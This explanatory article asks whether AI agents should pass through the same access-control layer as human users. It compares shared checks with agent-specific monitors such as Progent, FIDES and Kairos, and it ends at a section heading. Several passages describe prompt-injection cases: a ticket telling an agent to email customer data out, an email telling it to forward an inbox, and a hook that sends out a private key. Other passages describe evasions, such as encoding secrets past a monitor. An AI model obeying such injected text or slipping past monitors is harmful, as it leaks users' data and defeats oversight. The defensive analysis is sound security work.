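# Should AI agents pass through the same enforcement layer as human users?

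## What an enforcement layer is and how an AI agent reaches it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, on someone's behalf. A support agent might look up an order and issue a refund. A coding agent edits files and runs commands. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". The orders, refunds and files mostly sit in systems that people used before agents did. Those systems already have an enforcement layer, which is the mechanism that allows or refuses each action on a protected resource.

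Anyone who deploys an agent must choose whether to send its requests through the check that already governs people, use controls built only for agents, or keep the same check but give the agent less authority than the person it works for. Standards bodies have not settled the matter. In its paper, NIST asks readers how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf, among other basic questions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote it.

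### An access decision

Every access decision determines whether a principal may perform an operation on a resource. A principal is the person, program or service to which permissions belong, and its authority is everything it can do with them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a wall around each object that needs protection, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard compares something he knows with something the visitor presents. He may hold a list of authorized principals, or the visitor may carry an unforgeable ticket, which the paper calls a capability.

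*Understanding Cedar policies*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for its policy language Cedar, gives the example of a company that wants only one employee, John, to process refunds, up to a set limit. The rule permits a request if the principal is a signed-in user with the username John, the operation is the refund tool, the resource is one particular gateway, and the amount is below $500. If John requests a $120 refund, the rule matches and the refund goes through. If a colleague requests the same refund, no rule matches, so the system refuses by default. Any matching rule that forbids an action overrides every rule that permits it.

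A tutorial on writing policies sets a requirement of "$500 or less", but its rule tests for less than 500, so it refuses John at exactly $500. The mistake does little harm because John will complain. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend refusal as the default for this reason. A mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to block someone, who notices, while a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let someone in unnoticed.

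### What makes the check reliable

A correct rule doesn't help if a request can bypass the mechanism that applies it. The US Air Force had this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel whose conclusions were reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) worried most about the malicious user, a person with a legitimate account who programs the machine to get at other people's data. Computers of the time checked the memory references made by users' programs, but often not those made by the operating system, so an attacker only had to get the operating system to make the forbidden reference for him.

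Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a running program makes to data, programs or devices. It has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamperproof. If someone can alter the mechanism, nobody can guarantee its integrity or certify the system that relies on it.
- The system must always invoke it, for every program including the operating system, since the exempt program is the one an attacker will use.
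- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can show it to be complete and correct. Operating systems already ran past 100,000 instructions, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate one as a whole.

Anderson also specified that the monitor tests each reference against the authority of "the user on whose behalf the program is executing". Anderson was describing ordinary programs, but the same wording fits AI agents.

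Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from similar experience, three of which bear directly on agents. One of these, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also calls for caution in reusing an earlier approval, because the permission behind it may no longer hold. Finally, it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which is harder when a program is acting for a person.

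Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. This matters because ordinary use never exercises improper access paths, so someone has to find them by reading the code line by line. Least privilege means giving every program and user only the permissions the job needs. That limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

Another of the eight principles, least common mechanism, is to minimize machinery that many users share and depend on, because shared machinery can leak information between them and has to satisfy all of them. On its face, this counts against using one check for people and agents, while economy of mechanism counts in favour. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings and treated a violation as a reason to examine the design more closely. They did not think the principles alone could settle such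 a conflict.

Complete mediation is also harder to achieve than to claim. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel, the privileged core of the system. The paper's first version claimed mediation of all 123 paths by which a request could reach a resource. A recount in July 2026 found 59 paths, 43 of them with a check, and the author withdrew the claim.

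### Why the check has to sit outside the model

In most agents, the model only produces text, and a surrounding program executes any tool calls it finds in that text. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls and the contents of files as one stream, and it cannot reliably tell which source each part came from. This makes prompt injection possible, where an agent follows text in a web page, email or file as if it were an instruction from its user.

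*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Anderson's three requirements to the defenses of coding agents. A rule in the prompt, such as a request to stay in one directory, meets none of them. The model may fail to follow it, injected text can override it, and nobody can verify it in advance because its effect depends on a neural network. Such rules may well make an agent behave better most of the time, but they are not an enforcement layer, which has to sit between the model's output and the resource.

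### Four routes to a resource

An agent can use its user's credentials. In Microsoft's version, the user signs in to an application, which passes the user's token, a digital pass, to Microsoft's agent service. The service exchanges it for a token that carries both the agent's identity and the permissions the user delegated. The agent's request then goes through the same check as the user's own requests, and the agent cannot reach anything the user isn't authorized to access or hasn't consented to.

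A second route is a service account, which belongs to a program and often has wider permissions than any one user. The resource checks the request against the account's permissions, and the identity of the person who wanted the work done may have no effect on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes developers creating long-lived credentials for these accounts, embedding them in configuration files and attaching standing permissions that nobody reviews. Using such an account for an agent adds to these problems, because the agent chooses its actions at runtime from inputs the developer never saw.

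Microsoft advises against giving agents ordinary application accounts, which it designed for static, predictable workloads, or ordinary user accounts, which have security policies based on human sign-in patterns. Microsoft has an interest in this advice because it offers its own alternative, a separate class of agent identity. The mismatch is still plausible. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* points out that application accounts are designed for long-term stability and a known owner, while software often creates agents on the fly.

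Many agents reach resources through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The checks they meet there depend heavily on the server. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes authorization optional. Remote servers that support it must accept only tokens issued specifically for them, and must not pass any other token along. A server in front of a ticketing system therefore can't forward the token it received and needs a separate credential for that system, so one action can go through two checks under two different principals. Local servers that communicate directly with a program on the user's machine use whatever credentials the user or an administrator has put in the environment there.

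*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) reports that, of 7,973 working servers, 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication, 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth, the standard way for a user to grant a program limited access to an account. The first figure is not a count of breaches, since an open server that returns public weather data harms nobody, but it shows that connecting an agent through an MCP server does not guarantee that its access is checked.

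A gateway puts one checkpoint in front of many tools. Amazon offers one, and in March 2026 it made a policy check for that gateway generally available (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). John's refund rule is an example of such a policy. The gateway evaluates each request outside the agent's code, regardless of what the model has read or concluded. AWS promises this for every action that goes through the gateway, so the customer has to block any other routes to the same data.

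The remaining route is to work the computer as a person would, through a shell or a screen. A shell command runs with the permissions of the account that started the agent, usually the user's own, and the operating system checks the command against those permissions. Some products add controls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies permission rules inside its own process before a tool runs, while the operating system's kernel enforces a separate sandbox, according to a University of Vermont guide. Anthropic says the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools run outside it, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that a file write the file tool refused could go through the shell. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic's documentation suggests running the entire agent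 inside a container or virtual machine.

When an agent works through a screen, it clicks and types in a browser, and the website checks the session of whoever has logged in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, which announced a browser with a built-in agent, named the risk of the agent "taking actions as you on websites". In response, OpenAI offered a logged-out mode in which the agent uses no existing cookies, the small files that keep a session open (OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*). Hiding the password from the model is a different protection. In the cloud browser of ChatGPT Work, a later OpenAI product, the user types the password into a form that the model cannot see, but the browser keeps the cookies, so the agent can keep acting in the user's session without ever having had the password (MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*).

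### Three questions in one

Whether agents should pass through the same enforcement layer as people involves three questions: where the check happens, whose authority limits the request, and which rules apply. The answers can vary independently, so people who agree on one may disagree on the others.

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a single gateway that checks all callers but gives them different authority. It checks requests from a person, or from an agent working for that person, against the person's role, which the agent can never exceed. An agent working alone gets the role of its service account and cannot access anything that requires a user's identity. If a person triggers a tool that runs under a service account, the gateway first checks that the person may use the account. Without that check, anyone able to reach the tool would gain the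 account's full privileges. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it.

The rules can also differ even when the place of enforcement and the authority are the same. A company could let an employee issue a $500 refund by hand but require a second approval when an agent requests the same refund on the employee's behalf.

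*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, separates the question of who acts for whom from the question of how much authority passes between them. Another survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), notes that an identity can belong to the user, to the agent or to a single task, and that a task's identity expires soon after the task ends. So "the agent's permissions" may mean any of three sets of permissions, even at one checkpoint.

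The routes compare as follows, with shell and screen on separate lines because different systems check them.

| Route | Where the check happens | Whose authority limits the request | Which rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's credentials | The service that holds the resource | The user's, as far as the user delegated it | Those for people, plus any tied to the agent's identity |
| Service account | The service that holds the resource | The account's | Those for programs |
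| MCP server or gateway | The server or gateway, if it has a check, and often the service behind it | Depends on the credential at each check | Tool rules in front, the service's own rules behind |
| Shell | The operating system, plus any controls in the agent product | Usually the user's | File permissions, plus the product's rules |
| Screen | The website or application | The logged-in user's | Those for people |

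### A support ticket

The arguments that follow use the example of a company that holds 200,000 customer records. Ana, a support worker, may read 5,000 of them and issue refunds up to $500. The company also runs an AI agent for its support staff, and the agent's service account can read all 200,000 records. Ana asks the agent to answer one ticket about one customer.

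## The case for one path for people and agents

If Ana's company used one path for everyone, the agent answering her ticket would send its request to the customer database on her behalf instead of through its service account. The database would apply the same rules as when she opens a record in her browser. The agent could then read only the records Ana can read and refund no more than she can, and nobody would have to write a rule about agents.

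People who favour a single path see an agent as another client, and hold that a service should not trust its clients. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) classes agents with other software that makes requests to remote servers, however sophisticated the model, and concludes that the ordinary principles for authenticating and authorizing client applications apply. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access-control framework for agents, treats the agent as the central untrusted party. An agent asked to find a good flight may try to buy one. If the user never granted permission to purchase, the attempt fails, whatever caused it. The framework keeps the agent within its permissions but can't ensure that it picks the right flight.

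Much of the security guidance for AI products recommends checking authorization in the system the agent acts on. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises developers to build authorization into downstream systems instead of letting a language model decide what to allow, and to run each action in the context of the user who asked for it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, also recommends enforcing authorization at the affected resource, with controls that still work when the agent is mistaken or misaligned.

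Agents can go through the same enforcement layer as people without posing as them. OpenAI wants agents to have identities distinct from those of staff. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) also holds that agents should not impersonate users, but it considers limiting them with a company's existing policies more realistic than recreating those policies for agents. For public websites, *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes giving an agent the same presumption of access as its user, "no more, no less".

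### Counting the checks

The practical argument for one path is that it is easier to maintain. Suppose Ana's company has 40 access rules and three paths to its data: a web application, an API and a tool server for agents. If developers implement every rule separately on every path, they have to keep 120 checks right instead of 40. If each check independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 67% with one path (0.99^40) and 30% with three (0.99^120).

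An attacker needs only one faulty path. If a rule has an independent 1% chance of being wrong on each path, it has nearly a 3% chance of being wrong on at least one of three. But when a request has to pass two checks in a row, such as a gateway and then the database behind it, a forbidden request gets through only if both checks are wrong, which under the same assumptions happens once in 10,000 cases. So a tool server that calls the company's existing API can make the data safer, while one that reads the database directly adds another place where a rule can be wrong.

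The 99% is invented, and real error rates are hard to find. Broken access control again ranked first in OWASP's 2025 list of the most serious web application weaknesses, and 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one such weakness, according to CPO Magazine. If 3.73% were the chance of a fault on one path, three independent paths would raise it to about 11%. Tests miss faults, so the true figures are probably higher. The survey figure shows that developers make such mistakes fairly often even without agents, but not that extra paths cause them.

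The assumption most likely to be wrong is that errors are independent. A developer who misreads a requirement will probably misread it on all three paths, which moves the chance that every check is right from 30% toward 67%. The calculation also assumes that every path needs every rule. A tool server that can only look up tickets might need five of the 40 rules, which leaves 85 checks in total and a 43% chance that all are right.

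The argument also assumes that a check for every kind of caller is no harder to write than a check for one kind. That may be wrong, and Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about shared machinery applies here. If the extra conditions needed for agents lowered the reliability of each rule from 99% to 97%, one path would have about a 30% chance of being entirely right and would lose its advantage over three simpler ones.

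Sharing code gives much of the benefit of a single enforcement layer without forcing all traffic through one place. *Broken Access Controls*, a guidance page with OWASP's advice, recommends implementing access control once and reusing it throughout an application. If all three paths call the same 40 rules, developers have to get those rules and three connections right. If each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 43 are right is 65%.

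This works only if one call on each path covers everything. Often, developers have to remember the right call for each operation. That would mean 120 calls in addition to the 40 rules, and even if each call were 99.9% reliable, the chance of no mistakes in the rules or calls would be 59%. *ABSENTIA* (2026), a paper on detecting such mistakes, gives an example from a web application in which two routes share a login check that works as intended. One route returns an invoice by its number without checking that it belongs to the caller's account, so any logged-in user can read any invoice because the developer left out the ownership rule.

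Separate implementations also make rules harder to change, even if the company wrote all 120 checks correctly. If it lowers Ana's refund limit from $500 to $200, it has to make three updates, and the path updated last will keep allowing refunds of up to $500 until then.

### Salesforce and Microsoft 365 Copilot

In *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform*, Krishnaprasad explains that Salesforce, whose software holds customer records for many companies, routes all data access through one enforcement layer. Before returning any data, the layer applies the same policies whether the request comes from the user interface, an API or an autonomous agent. Policies can cover a whole type of object, one field or individual rows, and can mask values in the result. A row-level policy would confine Ana's agent to her 5,000 customers.

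Krishnaprasad regards the design's defining property as that it does not depend on how the agent behaves. The agent retrieves only what the access model permits, however it constructs a request and however many systems the request involves. Prompt injection can still change what the agent requests, but not the rules.

The layer's decisions still depend on whose permissions it applies. When a Salesforce agent works for a user, every downstream call carries the user's identity, while an autonomous agent uses its own system identity. The unified layer would therefore not be enough to protect Ana's company, because if the agent used its service account, the layer would correctly let it read all 200,000 records.

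MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration product, extends common policies to outside systems only where someone has configured them. Salesforce also adds some controls for AI, such as masking sensitive data and preventing outside model providers from keeping it. Krishnaprasad reports no tests of the layer and no count of requests it refused, so the account is better evidence that a large vendor can build a common check than that the check catches everything.

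Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word and Microsoft's other office programs, follows the same principle when it reads a company's documents and messages. When a user enters a prompt, Copilot first searches for relevant emails, chats and files through Microsoft Graph, the interface to the company's data. Microsoft limits this search to what the signed-in user may access. Copilot then sends the prompt and the material it found to the language model. If a user asks for the chief executive's private email but has no access to it, the text never reaches the model. Conditions that the company sets for its staff, such as an approved device or a second login factor, also apply to Copilot.

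Microsoft says Copilot uses the "same underlying controls for data access used in other Microsoft 365 services". The user's permissions also apply to the semantic index, which Copilot uses to find documents by meaning. This matters because the index contains information derived from the documents, so without permission checks it would be another way to reach them.

Existing permissions can give Copilot less access than its user. *How data is protected and audited in Microsoft 365* explains that Copilot can summarize an encrypted file with a sensitivity label only if the user has the rights to both view and extract its contents. Someone who can read the file but not copy from it therefore can't have Copilot summarize it. Companies already assign these rights to people, so Microsoft didn't need to create a separate permission for AI.

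The coverage is less complete outside Microsoft's own services. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that Microsoft's guidance, updated in August 2026, describes limits on how labels and encryption apply to some external data that agents use. The documentation also describes how Microsoft intends Copilot to work, and Copilot has sometimes failed to work that way. AWS has moved in the same direction. It dropped the separate permissions its tool servers once required, so the service behind the server now checks an agent's call the same way it checks a direct call.

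### Google's Beyond Zero

Salesforce and Microsoft connect agents to checks that largely existed already. Google has a more ambitious plan to rebuild the check for everyone. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes an architecture that makes a separate decision for each kind of operation on each piece of data, so someone might be allowed to read a document but not export it. The same system decides for people and agents, whether a request comes through a user interface, an API or an MCP server.

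The plan extends BeyondCorp, a security model that Google published in 2014. Under BeyondCorp, Google did not trust a request just because it came from inside the company's network, and checked the user's identity and device instead. But each check still granted or denied access to a whole application. Valente and Zalewski argue that this relied on users being human and acting at human speed, and on the application being the right level at which to control access. Agents request far more data than people do, and often hold all the permissions of a user who already has more than the job requires.

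Beyond Zero combines two kinds of control. The first is a fixed baseline of static policies, which Valente and Zalewski call the floor. For example, a company might bar anyone from opening its most sensitive documents without a work assignment that calls for them. Valente and Zalewski keep such rules because people can read them and verify in advance what they permit, which would be hard with a fully dynamic system.

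Before any request arrives, AI uses personnel records, project data and past behaviour to build what the paper calls a world model of the company. Preprocessing turns this information into attributes that rules can use, such as an employee's current customers or a document's sensitivity. Google prepares the attributes in advance because running a model on every request would take too long.

A reasoning engine sits above the static rules and assesses whether a particular action is safe, given what Google knows about the user and the resource. It can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge. Its fast checks evaluate detailed attributes at the moment of access and can, for instance, stop a support worker from opening a VIP's data. Its slower analysis covers many actions and might find that someone has opened 500% more files than their colleagues. For agents, the engine can also use logs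 of prompts, plans and tool calls to compare what the agent is doing with what its user wanted.

A challenge may require a written reason, a manager's approval, a tap on a security key or a selfie. If the risk looks more serious, the system can impose a containment, which withdraws some or all of a person's access. Some containments end when the person passes a challenge, while others last until the security team has interviewed the person and their manager.

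Valente and Zalewski illustrate this with SalesGenie, a fictional internal agent that may read sales reports. It tries to query a highly sensitive strategic planning document in Google Drive. In their telling, BeyondCorp lets the request through, because both the agent and the person who prompted it have valid credentials and permission to read sales reports. Beyond Zero has more to go on:

- The person works only on financial services accounts in the northeast, and has recently tried to reach other data unrelated to that work.
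- The document belongs to the highest tier of sensitivity, and normally only the strategy and finance teams use it.
- A policy requires a valid work assignment for data in that tier, and this person's assignment doesn't match.

The system then requires the person to confirm that they intended the agent's request and to get approval from the team that owns the data. In the example, the person fails to do so. A slower analysis finds signs that they are trying to take data out of the company, and the system contains them by cutting off access for both the person and the agent.

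Ana's permissions cover all 5,000 of her customers, so an ordinary shared check would let her agent read every customer's record to answer a single ticket. A layer like Google's could make a finer distinction, allowing the record that the ticket concerns and issuing a challenge when the agent starts opening the rest. It would also challenge Ana if she began opening thousands of records by hand.

It is hard to tell how much of this works in practice. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) report that early internal prototypes and deployments at Google have improved detection of access abuse and protection of intellectual property, but they give no figures. Valente and Zalewski don't report how often the engine wrongly challenges people or how long a decision takes. They write that Google must authorize tens of millions of machine-driven actions per second, but say the new architecture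 handles thousands of decisions per second, though they may have meant the second number loosely.

Other companies would have trouble copying the design. In InfoQ's *Beyond Zero*, a news report on the plan, Canva security manager Kane Narraway calls it aspirational and points out that the deployments are internal and some components don't exist yet. Companies also keep much of their data in vendors' software, and those vendors would have to let an outside system decide whether to allow each action. Valente and Zalewski list this among the changes they want from the industry. Until vendors make that change, a company can have one layer for the systems it controls and a different check in each product it rents.

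### A model inside the decision

Using AI to check an agent's actions seems to bring back the problem that an external check was supposed to solve, because text in an email that can mislead the agent may also mislead the model judging it. In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock accepts that an inferred intention can inform risk decisions, but warns that an attacker can shape that inference through the same text. A commenter quoted by InfoQ objected more bluntly, calling non-deterministic access controls "a terrible idea."

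The reply is that the static rules still apply. A system can require both the rules and the model to approve every request, so the model can only add refusals. An attacker who completely deceives the model then gains only what the rules alone would have allowed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* expresses this principle by separating information that informs a decision from information that grants authority. A year earlier, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) had recommended combining fixed controls with reasoning-based defenses. In November 2026, Google offered customers a preview of policies that let a judge model block an agent's tool call before it runs, according to *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026).

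I think this answers the claim that adding a model must make access control weaker.

The answer works only to the extent that the static rules are strict. If they let Ana's agent read 5,000 records, an attacker who fools the model can get all of them. Silverlock would therefore reduce what the agent can do, so that fewer decisions depend on the model. Silverlock considers this compatible with Google's approach.

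Beyond Zero also departs from the simple arrangement in a way that weakens the reply, because some of its static rules depend on attributes that AI produced. In the SalesGenie example, the rule about work assignments applies because the system has classified the document as highly confidential. If an attacker could get the document misclassified as routine, the unchanged rule would no longer protect it. Because the attributes are prepared in advance, people can at least inspect them before anyone relies on them.

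Valente and Zalewski also foresee using the engine to relax controls. It might excuse someone from touching a security key if they appear at their usual time and place. A model with that power can do more than add refusals, and deceiving it would remove a check that would otherwise have applied. A company that wants the full benefit of the static floor would have to keep such requirements in the floor, where the engine cannot waive them.

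Wrongly cutting off access can also do harm. Valente and Zalewski expect the system to make the vast majority of containment decisions without human review. An attacker who can't get the model to approve a theft might still plant text that makes Ana's agent behave suspiciously, and Ana could lose access to her customers' records while the security team investigates.

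## The case for controls built for agents

Suppose the ticket that Ana's agent is answering contains a hidden instruction to email the customer's account history to an outside address. Ana is allowed to read that customer's record and to email people outside the company, because her job involves both. A check that applies her permissions to each request therefore allows the agent to read the record and then send the email. Both decisions are correct under the company's rules, but the customer's data still goes to the outside address.

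A check of this kind keeps no record of the first request when the second arrives. It also has no information about why the agent is trying to send the email, what the agent has just read, or what it will do next. The case for agent-specific controls is that something in the path should track this, either between the model and its tools or around the whole machine the agent runs on.

### What a monitor can enforce

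The theory behind this position is older than language models. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers mechanisms that monitor a program as it runs and stop it when its next step would break the policy. Reference monitors and firewalls both work this way. Such mechanisms can use only the steps taken so far in the current run, so they can't take into account what the program will do later or what it would have done with different data.

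Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. For a rule to be a safety property, an observer must be able to judge each run without reference to other runs. A run that breaks the rule must also do so by some definite step, after which nothing can repair it. In symbols, if Γ is the set of permitted runs and a run σ is not in Γ, then for some i, no continuation of σ's first i steps is in Γ. "Ana never opens a record outside her 5,000" meets both conditions, since a run breaks the rule the moment she opens one.

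Information flow, meaning what someone can infer about protected data by watching the system, doesn't meet the first condition. An agent might read a customer's credit record and then email "request received" to a third party. If it would have sent those words whatever the record contained, the email reveals nothing. If it would have written something else for a customer in debt, the recipient learns that this customer is not in debt. The agent takes the same steps in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing this run with runs that never happened.

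So no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly the rule that nothing leaks. But such a monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's simple example that a program may not send anything after it has read a file. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the program has read a file. After the first read it blocks every send, which would have stopped the email in Ana's case.

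The theorem is therefore a weaker argument for agent-specific controls than it first appears. A shared check could keep that bit too, and Google's Beyond Zero already analyses sequences of actions. But Ana's agent has to read a record and write to someone on nearly every ticket, so a strict rule that forbids the combination would leave it unable to work. Designers of agent-specific controls try to block the leak while refusing fewer harmless actions.

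### Rules on tool calls

The most direct control is a list of the tool calls that the current task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call's name and arguments against such a list. As in Cedar, a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that allows it, and the program refuses any call that no rule allows. When it refuses a call, it sends the agent an error message with the reason, so the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

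Writing a list of allowed calls by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts this policy from the user's task and revises it as the agent learns more. An attacker who fooled that model could loosen the rules. Progent guards against this with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied. The solver determines whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If the update adds no permissions, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval.

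In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the drafting model proposes allowing three more tools. This expansion needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name, which needs no approval. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule covers sending email, so the call fails. If the injected text also leads the drafting model to propose such a rule, the solver flags it as an expansion.

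Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

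The experimenters automatically approved every expansion of permissions, to imitate a careless user. This makes the test hard, but it also removes the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval, so the figures mostly measure how well a language model writes rules. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that reviewing need not be much work.

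*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand. Progent's rules also don't track where data came from. A rule that lets Ana's agent email one customer doesn't stop the agent from including another customer's details.

### Labels that follow data

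Information-flow control attaches the missing facts to the data itself. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. Combined data takes the stricter label on each count. Say that Ana, her manager and the customer may read an account record, while Ana, her manager and the fraud team may read a note about it. A reply that draws on both can go only to people on both lists:

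{Ana, manager, customer} ∩ {Ana, manager, fraud team} = {Ana, manager}

If the agent tries to email that reply to the customer, the check before the tool call refuses.

Another policy lets the agent take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice. The user's request counts as trusted, but an email from outside doesn't. Nobody can reliably trace which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the strictest label of anything the model has read. Without some way around this, reading one outside email would prevent the agent from taking any consequential action for the rest of the session.

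FIDES keeps restricted data away from the main model. If a user asks the agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack, the emails go into a variable, and the model receives only the variable's name. It can request the transfer without reading the emails, so their contents can't influence that decision. When the next step depends on the text, a second model with no tools reads it and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy can accept a yes-or-no answer because an attacker controls only one bit of information.

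A one-bit answer can be enough to determine what an agent does. Ana's agent might ask whether the ticket requests a refund, and the customer's words would then determine whether money moves. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the November 2026 survey by Zhou and Zhang, gives the example of a source that answers yes or no when the agent asks whether it may release a draft outside the organization. Even with so short a reply, it matters whether the source has the authority to approve the release.

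FIDES also allows some leakage. It stops the agent from copying secrets to the wrong place, but an observer may still infer something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues allowed this deliberately, because preventing it would essentially mean refusing any publicly visible write after any secret read, which is close to Schneider's two-state monitor.

FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo with its policies on, but without them, practical attacks got past all the designs tested, including FIDES. With policy enforcement, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent loop when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. With the policy checks off, its machinery for hiding data reduced task completion by 6.3%. Shi and colleagues point out that someone also has to label the data sources in advance.

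### Monitors around the whole agent

A ban on sending works only if someone has found every way to send, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target", as Schneider put it. Agents make this harder because they write and run their own scripts, and because a tool can do more than its description states. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool that validates a software patch, as advertised, then silently deletes a file of group passwords. The tool call and its output look normal. Two defenses that examined only the agent's prompts, tool calls and outputs failed to stop the deletion, and a third avoided it only by refusing 31 of 39 harmless calls.

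Joos and Pradel instead intercept system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or start a process. Fixed rules and earlier decisions settle the routine calls, and a language model judges whether the rest are safe and necessary for the task. Across 340 attacks on coding agents, the defense cut the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. In runs without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% of tasks with the defense and 71.47% without it, and the defense added 47 seconds on average.

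*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor postpone its decision. The agent runs unmodified in a small virtual machine whose only exits are for files, network traffic and the user's terminal. Its effects reach the monitor as the same file and network operations whether it uses a tool or a script it has just written. The monitor refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source and the data may go to that destination, and it holds all other effects until a later decision.

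Meanwhile, the agent keeps working. Its file changes go into a temporary copy, and it gets a placeholder reply to any network request whose real response it doesn't need yet. A separate language model with no tools later reviews the held effects together with what the agent did next. The reviewing model can't overturn a refusal. When the agent needs a real response, for instance to read a web page, the model has to review the request before it goes out.

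In one example, a coding agent reads a setup guide with an instruction to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so the monitor holds the change. When the agent commits its work, the hook runs on the temporary copy and tries to send out the user's private key. The monitor blocks the transmission, and with that evidence the reviewing model discards the hook. A monitor that had to decide immediately would have either blocked legitimate setups or left the hook in place.

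Hempel and colleagues add that a monitor that can hold effects and release them later can enforce more than safety properties. Such a monitor still can't compare a run with runs that never happened, so Schneider's result on information flow applies to it too.

Kairos was tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, with GPT-4o. The AgentDyn figures for the other defenses come from the benchmark's paper.

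| Defense | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 1.7% | 51.7% |
| Kairos, refusing whatever it would have held | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

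Kairos's apparent gain on AgentDojo is about two tasks out of 97 in a single run, so it probably shows only that Kairos didn't reduce completion. Without postponement and review, Kairos completed half as many tasks and was not measurably more secure. CaMeL, which commits to a program before reading untrusted data, let through only 0.2% of AgentDojo attacks but completed 38.0% of the tasks. Progent collapsed on AgentDyn, probably because no one was there to approve the expansions that open-ended tasks need. Under attack on AgentDyn, Kairos completed 37.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% with no defense, because later steps depended on effects it was holding back.

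In another test, an attacker rewrote its injected text over six rounds to get past the defense, and succeeded in 8.8% of cases. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. Kairos detects sensitive data by matching text, so an agent could evade that part of the check by encoding a secret before sending it.

The security results don't show how well the virtual machine handles real scripts, because the benchmarks simulate their tools and Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos to them through an adapter. Hempel and colleagues also note that no existing benchmark builds an attack out of steps that are each legitimate, which is the kind of attack that motivates these controls.

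### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

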